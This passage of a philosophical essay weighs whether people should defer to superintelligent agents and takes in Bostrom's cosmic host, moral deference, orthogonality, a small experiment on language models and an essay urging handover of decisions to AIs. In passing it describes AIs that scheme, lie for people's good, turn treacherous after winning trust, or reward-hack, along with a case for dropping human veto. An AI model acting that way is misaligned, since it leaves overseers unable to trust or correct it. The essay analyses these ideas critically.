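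The members of the host may also conflict or have nothing to do with one another. Bostrom accepts this and replies that they could still favour a common norm, as two countries at war might both wish that a strong arbitrator would make them stop. That is a good reply, but two countries that want an arbitrator may still disagree about the settlement. Bostrom lists several ways to divide influence over cosmic norms, including one vote per civilisation, one vote per joule of energy, and more votes for the powerful. He says we should not insist on the scheme we find fairest if the cosmic order has a different one. But if the members have never agreed on a scheme, there is no such order to respect, and we can only try to help them agree on one.

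The most serious objection is that the host's rules might not be norms. People who share a norm expect one another to follow it, hold one another to it, and have to accept some limits in return. A rule that holds only because a stronger party can impose it with almost no effort is domination. If Hart's gunman made a thousand people hand over their money every week, they still would not share a norm of paying him.

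Cannon is hopeful about the host, arguing that intelligent beings tend to cooperate when their powers are roughly equal and that cooperation among superintelligences would in practice look like compassion. That may be how superintelligences treat one another, but they are far more powerful than we are, so the argument does not show that they would treat us the same way.

The best reply is that the powerful can create real norms among themselves that also protect others. States agreed on the laws of war, which protect children who had no part in making them. A soldier who shoots a child breaks a rule that his own side accepts, and people can hold him to it. Cosmic norms could be like this, and Bostrom suggests that we might be entitled to a small say in them. Whether a norm made by the strong is domination therefore depends on whether it also binds them in their dealings with the weak, and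 we can't infer that from the host's power.

### Building a good cosmic citizen

Bostrom thinks that if we build a superintelligence, we have reason to make it a good cosmic citizen, just as good parents raise their children to be good citizens. A good cosmic citizen is cooperative, respects the host's norms and does not assert itself too much.

Bostrom also thinks the host may want us to build a superintelligence, which could work out the cosmic norms better than we can and would be far more able to act on them. The host might not welcome a quarrelsome superintelligence, but one fully aligned with the host would shut itself down if it concluded that the host would prefer it not to exist, which limits how badly things could go from the host's point of view.

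Bostrom tentatively concludes that the host would dislike delays that greatly raise the chance that nobody ever builds superintelligence. He compares two six-month pauses. In one, a developer with a year's lead stops to check its safety measures. In the other, world leaders ban all use of advanced AI models. He thinks the ban is more likely to become permanent, because public hostility may harden and the agencies that enforce the ban may grow.

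Bostrom infers a lot about beings who have never told us what they want. The host might, for example, fear any new superintelligence that it couldn't be sure was friendly. He does say that his conclusion holds only if other things are equal, and that the host may be happy to wait while we learn to align AI, provided the wait doesn't make permanent failure much more likely.

It is not even clear that the host would want us to align AI with human values. It might, because human values are fairly easy to satisfy. Most of us would rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred, whereas an AI with the wrong goals might want everything. But if failed attempts at alignment across the cosmos tend to produce AIs with the same goal, and these AIs make up most of the host, Bostrom accepts that they might prefer our attempt to fail too. People who want AI to care about human beings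 would then have to work against the host, and it is hard to see what moral reason they would have to defer to it.

### Asking language models

The last of the five claims is that we, or an AI we build, could find out what the host wants. *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, describes a test of how existing language models respond to the idea. ECL stands for "evidential cooperation in large worlds", the theory that distant agents who reason alike should cooperate even if they can never communicate.

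The researcher began with a 37-clause document modelled on Anthropic's early "constitution", a set of principles for how its AI should behave. Six simulated delegates with different moral outlooks proposed amendments to each clause. According to the project's page, *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, they included a Kantian, a consequentialist and one who spoke for the cosmic host. A language model then combined the amendments into two versions, one assuming a 10% chance that the host exists and the other a 90% chance.

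Language models also wrote 30 scenarios based on science fiction, fantasy and indigenous stories. In each, the tested model had to choose among answers that favoured human welfare, the reduction of suffering, or the host's preferences. Most models answered the scenarios three times under each condition, with or without a constitution in the prompt.

Without a constitution, Google's Gemini 3 Pro put the host's answer first 18% of the time, compared with 7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 mostly chose to reduce suffering. The 90% constitution raised Gemini's figure to 35%, and the 10% version lowered it by 15 percentage points. The table shows how the 90% constitution changed the first choices of three Claude models, in percentage points.

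| Model | Human welfare | Reducing suffering | The host's preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −18 | +15 | +4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −14 | +5 | +10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −3 | 0 | +3 |

To test whether Gemini was just reacting to the mention of aliens, the researcher wrote another constitution that mentioned neither aliens nor simulations. It asked the model to reason as if it were choosing a policy for many similar agents. Gemini 3 Pro moved even further towards the host's answers, by 25 points. This suggests that it was responding to the reasoning. However, the new constitution also left out a rule that gave priority to preventing severe suffering, which could explain some of the difference. In a scenario where trillions of simulated beings were in pain, that rule had led several models to abandon the host's answer.

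The researcher also had two copies of an older model, Claude Opus 4.1, debate the idea. The copy told to be slightly more sympathetic to the host had mostly conceded to the critic after about 24 turns. One argument raised in the debate was that deferring to simulators and deferring to aliens would need quite different justifications, a fair criticism of Bostrom's definition.

These tests were small. Gemini's rise of 17 points amounts to about five scenarios out of 30, and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rose by only 12 points. Answers differed considerably between companies, which suggests that they reflect how each company trained its models more than any shared insight into cosmic norms. Bostrom could reply that his argument was about superintelligence, and that none of these models was superintelligent. But even a superintelligence could not have shown in this test that it knew what the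 host wanted, because language models wrote the answers that were treated as the host's.

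## A superintelligent adviser on moral questions

A superintelligence built by people could answer their questions, whereas the cosmic host has told us nothing. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that a superintelligence's beliefs on most topics would probably be more likely than ours to be true, so we should defer to its opinion whenever feasible. He calls this the principle of epistemic deference.

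### From facts to morals

The argument combines a prediction that the machine will be right more often than we are with a rule that people should adopt the opinion of whoever is more likely to be right. EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference* describes this rule as a heuristic, so it allows exceptions.

Bostrom does not treat morality as one of the exceptions, though it might be one. He introduces the principle while discussing which values to give a superintelligence. People may be wrong about what is morally right, and even about what they want, so if they build their best guess into the machine, they will also build in their mistakes. He would rather let the machine work out some of this, since it may avoid errors that people make.

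Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, argues that someone who rejects moral truth and justified moral belief altogether should stop making moral judgments. A person who denies that anyone can be a moral expert because she thinks there are no moral truths to know would therefore have no reason to prefer her own judgments to a machine's. Nor would she have one if she thought people disagree too much about morals for anyone to be reliable, because that is also a reason to doubt herself.

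### What a person who defers gives up

Even when the source is good, many people dislike moral deference, which means believing that an act is right or wrong because someone else says so. Covaci (2019), in *Against Moral Deference*, quotes an example from the philosopher Robert Howell, who imagines that Google releases an app called Google Morals. Users can ask it whether the pleasure of a steak justifies the animal's suffering and get the answer. Howell thinks there is something wrong with using the app, although few people would mind looking up a fact about physics.

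Hills thinks that people who defer miss out on moral understanding. Suppose a mother asks a machine whether she may read her daughter's diary, and it answers no. If the machine is reliable, she now knows that reading the diary would be wrong. But she may not be able to explain why, or to work out whether she may read her daughter's messages if the girl doesn't come home one night. On Hills's account, moral understanding is a set of abilities, such as following and giving explanations, drawing the right conclusion from the reasons, and doing the same in similar cases. People develop these abilities through practice, and an answer without an explanation usually doesn't teach them.

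Understanding also affects how much credit someone deserves. Kant contrasted a shopkeeper who gives the right change out of duty with one who does it out of self-interest. Hills considers a third shopkeeper, who gives the right change only because someone told her it was right. She does the right thing and may mean well, but Hills denies that her act has moral worth, because she isn't responding to the reasons that make it right.

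Hills does not object to advice that the hearer assesses critically, and a superintelligence might be a very patient teacher. If it can explain its answer, the mother can understand the reasons and no longer needs to defer. Deference matters most when the reasons are too complicated for her to follow, and in those cases she could not have understood them anyway. In *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013), Richard Chappell grants that someone else's word gives us knowledge at best, and that relying on it may be less than ideal, but denies that we would do better to ignore it.

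Hills also accepts that some people do better to find a good adviser and do what the adviser says. She discusses Karen Jones's example of Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at spotting it. Jones thinks Peter should have believed the women around him when they said certain men were sexist, even when he couldn't see why. We might all be in Peter's position compared with a superintelligence that has excellent moral judgment.

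*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* attributes the unease to our suspicion of deferring to an epistemic peer, someone in no better position to know than we are. Most people are roughly our peers on moral questions, but a superintelligence might not be, so the unease might not apply to it. This explanation doesn't fit Howell's example very well, though, since many people would still be uneasy about Google Morals if they thought it was more reliable than they were.

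Other defences of moral deference would not apply to a machine so easily. Covaci describes McShane's argument that relying on a friend's moral judgment is a way of trusting her and therefore part of a close friendship, and Wiland's argument that believing people whom others ignore out of prejudice helps to repair an injustice. Neither argument gives anyone much reason to defer to a superintelligence unless it is a friend or a victim of prejudice.

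### Enoch and the vote on the war

Enoch defends moral deference as a way to protect the people a mistake would harm. In his example, as Covaci describes it, Enoch has to vote on whether to fund a war. He has an opinion, but his friend Alon is usually right about such things, and Enoch always ends up agreeing with him. If Enoch follows his own opinion this time, he accepts a higher risk of wronging other people. In *Moral Deference*, he argues that we have a duty to minimise that risk when other things are equal, so deferring to someone more reliable is sometimes morally required.

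Other things may not be equal if Enoch loses some autonomy or moral understanding by deferring. He replies that neither is valuable enough to justify the extra risk to others. He also thinks it would be self-defeating to take that risk for the sake of moral understanding, since part of the point of moral understanding is to help us treat people rightly, and taking the risk would show that we had little of it.

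I think this is the strongest argument that not listening to a superior adviser can be a moral failure. It does not depend on fear of the adviser or on any right the adviser has to our obedience. It also supplies a premise that the argument about advice needed, that the hearer has no good reason to take the extra risk. Wanting to make up one's own mind may be a good reason when choosing a husband, but it is a poor one when voting to send other people to war.

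Enoch's argument is compatible with much of what Hills values. As Covaci notes, Enoch is mainly concerned with how to act, so he can vote as Alon advises and go on thinking about the question. Knutzen, in *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, argues that forming a moral belief on someone's word is less troubling than keeping it on that basis. I can go on citing you for twenty years on how far arctic foxes range, but something has gone wrong if, after twenty years, your word is still my only reason for thinking it wrong to hunt them to extinction. Knutzen thinks there is a presumption against moral deference that other reasons can outweigh, and that deference is called for only when the matter is urgent. Many moral questions can wait, though Enoch's vote cannot.

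Even when there is no time to wait, the more reliable judge's opinion may not settle what to do. Suppose Alon thinks a war is just, Enoch thinks it is unjust, and Alon is right in 85% of their disagreements. Suppose also that refusing to fund a just war would do one unit of harm and funding an unjust war would do ten. Voting for the war then has an expected harm of 1.5 (0.15 × 10), and voting against it has an expected harm of 0.85 (0.85 × 1). Enoch should therefore vote against the war, even though he believes Alon is probably right that it is just. The result would be different if Alon's advice was about how to vote and he had already allowed for the chance that he was wrong about the war.

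Covaci argues that repeated deference is bad to some extent because it replaces the practice through which people develop and maintain their ability to deliberate. Enoch could answer that staying in practice is not worth wronging anyone. But someone who can no longer think through a moral question can't notice when her adviser starts giving terrible advice, which also puts other people at risk. She may therefore have a duty to them to keep thinking for herself, even if she usually acts on the advice.

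The hardest part of applying Enoch's argument to a superintelligence is establishing that the superintelligence is reliable. Enoch trusts Alon because he keeps ending up agreeing with him, which is decent evidence that a friend is reliable if the friend is no more persuasive than anyone else. A superintelligence might be able to talk people into almost anything, so their later agreement would be much weaker evidence. A better test would be to train a system only on writings that took slavery for granted and see whether it concluded that slavery was wrong. But even that would test the system only on a question we think we have already answered.

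### Knowing, telling and caring

Alon presumably knows a lot about right and wrong, cares about it, and tells his friend what he thinks. A machine might do only some of these things. One that knew what was right and reported it honestly could be an excellent adviser even if it didn't care about morality, just as an ethics professor who cheats on her taxes can still teach the subject well. But a machine that doesn't care about morality may also have no reason to be honest.

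Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that a superintelligence might well come to care. His example is Bostrom's machine that, in trying to make as many paperclips as possible, turns everything, including people, into paperclips. Petersen points out that this goal is vague. It doesn't specify whether staples count, or whether a paperclip counts if it is too small to hold any paper, or if the machine has used up all the paper and everyone who might have used the clip. Nobody could answer every such question in advance, so the machine would have to work out for itself what its goal was.

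This raises a puzzle that Petersen traces to David Hume. To learn a goal, the machine needs some standard for telling when it has the goal right. But if it changes its goal to meet a standard, meeting that standard seems to have been its real goal all along. Petersen answers that the standard can be coherence, meaning how well all the machine's aims and beliefs fit together when none of them is treated as fixed. He thinks people do something similar when they work out what they really want.

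A coherent agent also has to cooperate with its own future selves. Petersen borrows the character Hortense from the philosopher Sharon Street. Hortense doesn't care about any pain she will feel on a future Tuesday, so she books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save on anaesthetic. She knows she will be horrified when the day comes, so she has to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. To avoid this kind of conflict with itself, a machine has to treat its later selves as partners.

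Petersen thinks that because software can copy and rewrite itself, the machine would see no sharp line between a future self and a descendant with the same goal. It would also see no sharp line between itself and the people who gave it the goal. Those people wanted paperclips they could use, and their aims are connected to everyone else's. The machine would end up trying to make all these aims fit together, which Petersen thinks is more or less what ethical reasoning is.

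Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. He admits that his argument fails for a machine whose goal is simple enough to specify exactly, such as making clips of a given alloy, shape and size. The step from the designers' aims to everyone's also seems weak, because two things can differ even when no sharp line divides them, as day and night do. The machine could also study its designers' wishes to learn what they meant by "paperclip" without adopting their wish to stay alive.

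In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung defends Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. Critics reply that moral reasoning is part of intelligence, so a superintelligence would realise that making endless paperclips was pointless. Dung grants that a superintelligence might write the world's best ethics papers. But if it wanted only paperclips, it would have no motive to change its goal, because doing so would probably mean fewer paperclips.

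Olle Häggström has suggested a way to connect moral knowledge with motivation. If there are objective moral truths, a superintelligence could know them, and nobody can sincerely judge that she ought to do something without being motivated to do it, then it seems to follow that a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards the first premise, moral realism, and about 41% towards the third, about motivation.

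Dung answers that the claim about motivation concerns what counts as a sincere moral judgment. Philosophers who accept it can still admit that a professor might give flawless lectures on ethics and be unmoved by them, but they would say she was not really making moral judgments. Likewise, if a superintelligence said that killing was wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, they would conclude that it hadn't sincerely judged killing to be wrong. The claim therefore doesn't imply that a superintelligence that says killing is wrong will refrain from killing.

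Dung also appeals to how developers train AI. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to earn as much reward as it can, and developers can train a capable system to pursue almost any reward they choose. Some programs trained on video games have learned to go in circles forever because this earned points. Dung leaves open whether developers could use any reward at all to train a system with a superintelligence's range of abilities.

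Dung's argument is the more convincing of the two, but it is mostly about whether the machine would care about what is right. Bostrom's principle requires the machine to know what is right, and Dung concedes a good deal on that point. There is still some reason to doubt that it would know. Petersen mentions Allan Gibbard's suggestion that a Caligula who wanted as much suffering as possible could be thoroughly coherent. If moral reasoning consists largely of making one's views coherent, a very intelligent machine that started with bad values might only become more consistently bad.

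Under Bostrom's principle, we should defer to the machine's opinion, but even if it does know what is right, we know its opinion only through what it tells us. A machine that wanted only paperclips would give whatever advice led to the most paperclips. As Danaher's comparison with the treacherous turn suggests, that might include years of excellent advice while it was winning our trust. A machine that cared about us might also lie if it thought we would behave better for believing something false.

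### What people expect of a cleverer machine

Most people may not separate intelligence from morality this carefully. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, found in nine experiments with nearly 4,000 participants that people expect a more intelligent AI to be more moral.

In one experiment, 695 people in Britain read about either a man called Tom or an AI system called OmegaAI. Experts had rated the agent very high or very low in either intelligence or morality. Agents described as intelligent received higher morality ratings than those described as unintelligent. In another experiment, with 739 people, the agent started out low in one of these traits, which then rose dramatically after Tom took a pill or OmegaAI benefited from an advance in machine learning. A rise in intelligence again led people to expect more morality, and the effect was larger for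 the AI.

"Moral" could mean knowing what is right or wanting to do it, so Myers and Everett then asked about these separately. They measured moral competence with questions about understanding moral norms, predicting good and bad outcomes, and explaining why an act was right or wrong. They measured moral motivation with questions about avoiding harm, helping others and being fair. They told participants that "intelligence" meant only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they were. This is close to how Bostrom and Dung use the word, and it allows a highly intelligent person to have harmful goals, such as poisoning someone.

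People still inferred good motives despite the definition. The 362 participants rated an agent, either Tom or OmegaAI, before and after a leap in intelligence. Ratings of moral competence rose by about 2.4 points on a seven-point scale for both agents. Ratings of moral motivation rose by about 0.8 points for Tom and 1.75 for OmegaAI. Trust in OmegaAI rose by about two points, but trust in Tom hardly changed.

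In the last experiment, 365 people said directly how much they expected the leap in intelligence to change the agent. The table gives the average expected change divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much the answers varied. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one.

| Expected increase in | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Moral competence | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Moral motivation | 0.92 | 0.89 |
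| Trustworthiness | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Danger | 0.46 | 0.20 |

Participants expected the more intelligent AI to be both more trustworthy and more dangerous, which makes sense if it would mean well but could do more damage when something went wrong. Those who expected larger gains in moral motivation also tended to expect larger gains in trustworthiness. Among people who expected similar gains in motivation, those who expected more moral competence tended to expect slightly less trustworthiness. So people's trust depended mainly on whether they thought the AI was morally motivated, which Dung thinks intelligence does not guarantee.

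Myers and Everett acknowledge that more capable AI systems currently tend to match human moral intuitions better, but they attribute this largely to deliberate safety training. People who credit intelligence may therefore be right about current systems for the wrong reason, and they would misjudge a powerful system whose developers had skipped that training. The participants judged imaginary agents and had nothing at stake. But if people make the same assumption in real decisions, many will defer to a superintelligence on moral questions just because it is intelligent.

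### Epistemic heed

Cheng-hung Tsai and Hsiu-lin Ku propose a compromise between deferring to a superintelligence and relying on ourselves. They start from a worry raised by Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman, who follow Aristotle in thinking that people live well partly by exercising practical judgment. A judge who lets an algorithm decide sentences gets less practice at judging and may become worse at it, even if the sentences are fairer. Tsai and Ku ask how much of this worry would remain if the machine were a perfect superintelligence that shared our values.

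One proposal is the principle of epistemic heed, that we should use our own reason as much as possible while heeding the superintelligence's opinion whenever possible. A person reaches her own judgment, then finds out what the machine thinks and why. If they disagree, she takes the machine's superior position seriously and looks for the source of her mistake. She then makes a decision that takes both views into account, and tends to follow the machine when it is clearly in a better position to know.

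Someone who favours deference could object that thinking a question through is wasted effort if the machine is right anyway. Tsai and Ku reply that people who could drive sometimes walk because walking is good for them, and it would be silly to criticise them for being slow. This is a good reply when only the walker's own time is at stake, but someone taking a neighbour with a heart attack to hospital should drive. When her mistakes would harm other people, a person who heeds a perfect adviser should nearly always end up doing what it recommends. She can still think the question through beforehand, like a radiologist who reads the scan before looking at the program's result.

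Heeding makes more sense when the machine might be wrong, because comparing its reasons with our own can then also catch its mistakes. A community may also have reason to keep some independent thinkers, even if most of them are wrong, because if everyone adopts the same expert's opinion, nobody is left to notice what the expert missed.

### Handing over the decision

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions in our place, which goes well beyond asking them for advice. Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous writer who was a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought, published the essay in June.

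The case for this is that AIs could make better decisions than people. They could be more virtuous, because developers can aim for virtue and evolution did not. They could also be more intelligent, and act fast enough to keep up with a world that other AIs were changing. Bentham's Bulldog wants these AIs to be "morally reflective", meaning they examine moral arguments and sometimes change their values as a result. Almost every past society did terrible things that its members thought were fine. It would be suspicious if ours were an exception, and an AI that preserved our present values would also preserve any mistakes in them.

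Bentham's Bulldog thinks a great deal depends on getting difficult moral questions right. On one view, the best future contains the most total happiness, even if it is spread over vast numbers of lives barely worth living. On another, an extra life makes the world better only if it is happy enough, so that future might be worse than an empty universe. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a world run on a sensible compromise between moral views would have less than a tenth of the value of the best one, and that a world where nobody aimed at the good would have less than a tenth of the compromise world's value, or under 1% of the best. These guesses assume that we can measure such different futures on a single scale.

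The essay sets conditions that AIs should meet before we hand over most critical decisions.

- **Alignment**: there is strong evidence that they are not secretly scheming, such as good behaviour when they had the chance to misbehave, or research that reveals their motives.
- **Philosophical ability**: they want to find moral truths, and sometimes hold views that people don't.
- **No lock-in**: they remain willing to change their values for good reasons.
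- **Coherence**: their preferences are stable unless they find a good reason to change them.
- **Intelligence**: they far surpass us before they make most of the decisions.
- **Testing**: they have already done well at lower-stakes work, such as running a company, and people have spent some time making major decisions in consultation with them.

The condition about philosophical ability is hard to check. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether the AIs are better at philosophy than the best humans. But Dung's ethics professor could pass that test without caring about anyone, and a persuasive AI might impress philosophers with bad arguments. Trust in the AIs' moral advice therefore has to rest mainly on the condition about alignment.

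Bentham's Bulldog responds to the objection that humans would lose their say by arguing that most future minds may be digital, and that keeping power in human hands would disenfranchise them. Humans could also keep control of the solar system while AIs decided what to do with the rest of the universe. Bentham's Bulldog also suggests that AIs from several developers could be required to agree on a plan, to prevent a company or government from using them to seize power. An early handover could include a legal process for taking power back, to guard against irreversible mistakes.

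Another objection is that people may not like what the AIs discover. An environmentalist may care about forests rather than about doing whatever turns out to be best. Enoch uses a similar distinction to explain why moral deference seems odd. We expect good people to be moved by the particular things that make an act right or wrong, such as the deaths a war would cause, but someone who defers may be moved only by the thought that the act is right. Bentham's Bulldog replies that we have reason to want what we would want if we knew more, just as someone about to drink from a poisoned glass has reason to put it down. This works well for the glass because the drinker already wants to live, but it is less clear that the environmentalist has reason to give up forests for something she would care about only after a superintelligence had changed her mind.

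The most important objection on the question of what we owe a superior adviser is that humans could take the AIs' advice and still make the decisions. Bentham's Bulldog compares this to giving a beginner a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. People would also tend to veto the wrong things. They are most likely to reject advice that conflicts with their habits, such as advice to take wild animals' suffering seriously, and their worst moral mistakes are probably the ones they least want to correct.

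Chess players agree on what counts as winning, and Carlsen wants to win. An AI making moral decisions might want something else, and a veto would guard against that. Enoch faces a much smaller risk in listening to Alon, because he still casts his own vote and can stop listening before the next one. Someone who has handed over the power to decide may not be able to take it back, so an honest machine that doesn't care about morality could be a safe adviser but not a safe ruler.

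In a simple model, whether people should keep a veto over an AI's decisions depends on how often they would wrongly overrule a good AI. Suppose people have to make 1,000 equally important decisions and would get 70% of them right on their own. A good AI would get 95% right, but there is a 10% chance that the AI is bad and gets every decision wrong. If people hand over all the decisions permanently, they can expect 855 right answers. Suppose instead that they keep a veto, and that if the AI is bad, they realise it after 50 decisions and carry on without it. Keeping the veto is then better only if they overrule a good AI rarely enough to get more than about 88% of decisions right.

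If the chance of a bad AI is only 1%, the threshold rises to about 94%, and the veto is worth keeping only if people hardly ever misuse it. So the better our evidence that an AI is good, the stronger the case for giving up the veto. But some mistakes would end human history, so people couldn't learn from them. That is a reason to want much better evidence before giving up control, and also to prevent people from making such mistakes themselves.

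Even if letting AIs decide for us would produce better decisions, it would not follow that they were entitled to make them. Estlund's question to experts, "what makes you boss?", applies to AIs too. Bentham's Bulldog replies that we already let elected representatives decide for us and don't let children vote, and suspects that democracy is valuable only for its results. But voters can remove their representatives, and children can vote once they grow up. Bentham's Bulldog also predicts that people would ignore AI advice about wild animals. If so, it is hard to see why they would agree to give AIs the power to act on it. He suggests that they might do so for other reasons, as a chief executive might hand over to a more competent successor despite some differences in values.

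Letting an AI carry out a task is also different from letting it govern. A passenger in a self-driving car still chooses where to go, whereas Bentham's Bulldog wants AIs to choose the destination as well. But democratic control might not preserve this distinction for long. Bentham's Bulldog proposes giving AIs the vote as one way to hand over power, and they could eventually outnumber us.

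## Whether failing to listen is a moral failure

Enoch would be mistaken if he ignored Alon and voted for an unjust war, and a man who laughed at a gunman might be foolish, but it doesn't follow that either did something morally wrong by not listening. One could object that a superior agent offers us only better information and reasons to be afraid. Ignoring the information would then be an error, and ignoring the danger would be imprudent. On this view, people who call either failure immoral are only making the same criticism more sternly.

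### Acting from fear or hope

Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) supports one version of this objection. For Kant, a person's will is autonomous when she acts on a principle because she could want everyone to act on it. Her will is heteronomous when the rule she follows comes from something else, such as a reward she wants or a punishment she fears. "Pay him or he will shoot you" is what Kant calls a hypothetical imperative, because it guides only someone who wants to stay alive. He thinks moral requirements are categorical, meaning that they apply to us whatever we want.

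Kant used this distinction against theories that base morality on God's will. If we first decide what goodness is and then assume that God wants it, we already have a morality and don't need God's will for one. If we leave goodness out, all that remains is a being who desires glory and has terrible power, and Kant thought a system built on that would be the opposite of morality. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), he imagines God and eternity standing constantly before our eyes. People would seldom break the moral law, but they would behave like puppets, most obeying out of fear, a few out of hope and nobody out of duty.

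Kant's argument explains why someone who complies out of fear earns no moral credit, but it doesn't follow that refusing would be permissible. A father who feeds his children only because he fears prison earns no credit either, but he would still do wrong if he let them starve. So the charge of heteronomy refutes the claim that we morally ought to obey because we will suffer otherwise. It doesn't refute the claim that we ought to pay a hostage-taker because the hostage will otherwise die, and it doesn't apply to the radiologist who accepts a more accurate reading for her patient's sake.

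### Who may hold us to account

In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), Stephen Darwall imagines that someone is standing on your foot. You or a bystander could point out to him that your pain is bad and that he is well placed to end it. You could instead demand that he get off, because it is your foot and he has no right to stand on it. This would give him what Darwall calls a second-personal reason, which depends on your authority to make the demand and to hold him accountable if he ignores it. Darwall thinks that to have any moral obligation is to be answerable to people who are entitled to demand that we fulfil it and to blame us if we don't.

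Neither wisdom nor force entitles anyone to obedience. Darwall builds on P. F. Strawson's point that the usefulness of blaming a man is the wrong kind of reason for thinking him guilty. Likewise, a speaker's power to hurt us is the wrong kind of reason for thinking that we owe him obedience. Darwall makes a similar objection to Raz. A saver might end up richer if she treated a brilliant investor's tips as orders. She may be foolish to ignore them, but the investor has no standing to call her to account if she does.

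But other people may have that standing. The radiologist's patient can demand that she take care, and a dead hostage's family can ask why you wouldn't pay a thousand dollars. Darwall can also allow for victims who can't speak for themselves, such as babies, because he thinks the rest of us can make demands on their behalf as members of the moral community. So on his theory, the superior agent has no complaint, but the hearer still isn't free to ignore the agent. The only possible exception is a hearer who risks only her own interests, because then there might be nobody to complain.

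A superior agent can have complaints of its own. If we broke a promise to a very wise being, it could demand an explanation, but so could an unintelligent one.

### If no moral judgment is true

J. L. Mackie defended an error theory of morality in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). He thought that people who call an act wrong mean there is an objective requirement not to do it, whatever anyone wants. He argued that such requirements would be unlike anything else in the world and that we would need a strange faculty to detect them. He concluded that they do not exist and that judgments that presuppose them are false, just as any claim that a witch cursed a cow is false if there are no witches.

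If Mackie's error theory is right, neither the radiologist who ignored the source nor the villain who shot the hostage did anything morally wrong. The theory therefore can't show that ignoring a superior agent is merely imprudent while other failures are immoral.

Error theory may also undermine the judgment that the radiologist made a mistake. "You ought to believe the more reliable source" seems to apply to people whether or not they want to know the truth. If moral requirements that apply regardless of what people want are too strange to exist, requirements about what to believe probably are too. Jonas Olson, who defends error theory in *Moral Error Theory* (2014), accepts this consequence. He can still say that the source's report would help a radiologist who wants correct diagnoses, but one who didn't care about being correct could disregard it.

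Mackie thought people still needed moral rules to live together, because their sympathy for one another is limited. He spent much of the book discussing which rules to have.

### Foot's volunteers

The objection assumes that prudence depends on what a person wants and morality does not. Philippa Foot questioned this in *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972). She pointed out that rules of etiquette don't depend on what we want either. The rule that a guest should answer a third-person invitation in the third person still applies to a guest who finds it silly, but few people conclude that the guest must have a reason to follow it. Foot argued that even if moral rules apply to everyone, they may likewise give no reason to people who don't care about what morality protects.

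Foot thought that such a person may be cruel or unjust without being irrational. She compared decent people to volunteers in an army, who fight for justice because they care about it. Some readers feared that morality would collapse if it depended on what people cared about. Foot replied that the people of Leningrad were not troubled by the thought that only their shared devotion to the city stood between them and the Germans.

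On this view, a radiologist who does not care about her patients may have no reason to listen to the source, but she is still callous. Her fault is moral rather than prudential because it affects someone else's interests. It need not involve a special "ought" that binds her whatever her aims. Foot later changed her mind and argued in *Natural Goodness* (2001) that someone who disregards other people's needs is reasoning badly. If so, the radiologist does have a reason to listen.

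### Morality built from prudence

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier tried to derive morality from self-interest. He developed the Hobbesian idea that moral rules are limits rational people would agree to place on themselves because everyone gains from them.

Suppose two people get 2 each if they both cooperate and 1 each if they both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Each does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so two people who simply maximise their own gains end up with 1 each. Gauthier recommends becoming a "constrained maximiser", who cooperates with people she expects to cooperate too.

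Suppose half the population are constrained maximisers and the rest always cheat. Two constrained maximisers recognise each other 90% of the time and otherwise both cheat, and a cheat fools a constrained maximiser 10% of the time. Constrained maximisers then average 1.4 per encounter and cheats average 1.1. If people are right about each other only 60% of the time, cheats average 1.4 and constrained maximisers 1.1. So keeping fair agreements does better than cheating, provided people can tell reliably enough who keeps them.

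Gauthier's account gives the argument about threats little support, because his agreements require each side to gain from the other's restraint, and an agent that can take whatever it wants gains little from ours. Even if morality comes from prudence, then, ignoring someone who can ruin us might be imprudent without being immoral. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who were too weak to make us feel their resentment, which is our position relative to an almighty God or the cosmic host. He thought we should treat such creatures gently but would owe them no justice.

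Gauthier also held that some bargains do not bind. He imagined masters who free their slaves on the understanding that the slaves will go on serving them willingly. Once they are free, the former slaves have no reason to keep the bargain, because coercion was their only reason for accepting it. His theory therefore gives a hostage-taker no claim to obedience. It also gives an overwhelmingly powerful agent few reasons to enter into a moral relationship with us.

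### Careless mistakes

A better reply to the objection is that some errors of judgment are themselves moral faults. In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), W. K. Clifford describes a shipowner who is about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. People have suggested to him that it may not be safe, but an overhaul would be expensive. So he reminds himself that the ship has survived many storms, trusts in Providence, and talks himself into sincerely believing that it is sound. The ship sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance.

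Hardly anyone would say that Clifford's shipowner was only mistaken about his ship. He believed it was safe because he didn't want to pay for repairs, even though other people's lives were at stake. Clifford adds that the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely.

In *Skepticism about Moral Responsibility* (2004), Gideon Rosen doubts that we can often blame people for what they do in ignorance. He argues that they are to blame only if their ignorance results from something they did while knowing it was wrong, and that we can rarely be sure it does. The shipowner may meet this condition, because he had doubts and suppressed them. Being warned also matters, as it did for the radiologist who knew the source's record.

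### What children think an authority can change

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg thought that young children hardly distinguish what is wrong from what merely brings trouble. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, he held that children up to about six think of wrong behaviour as behaviour that people typically punish. In Hart's terms, they would understand being obliged but not having an obligation.

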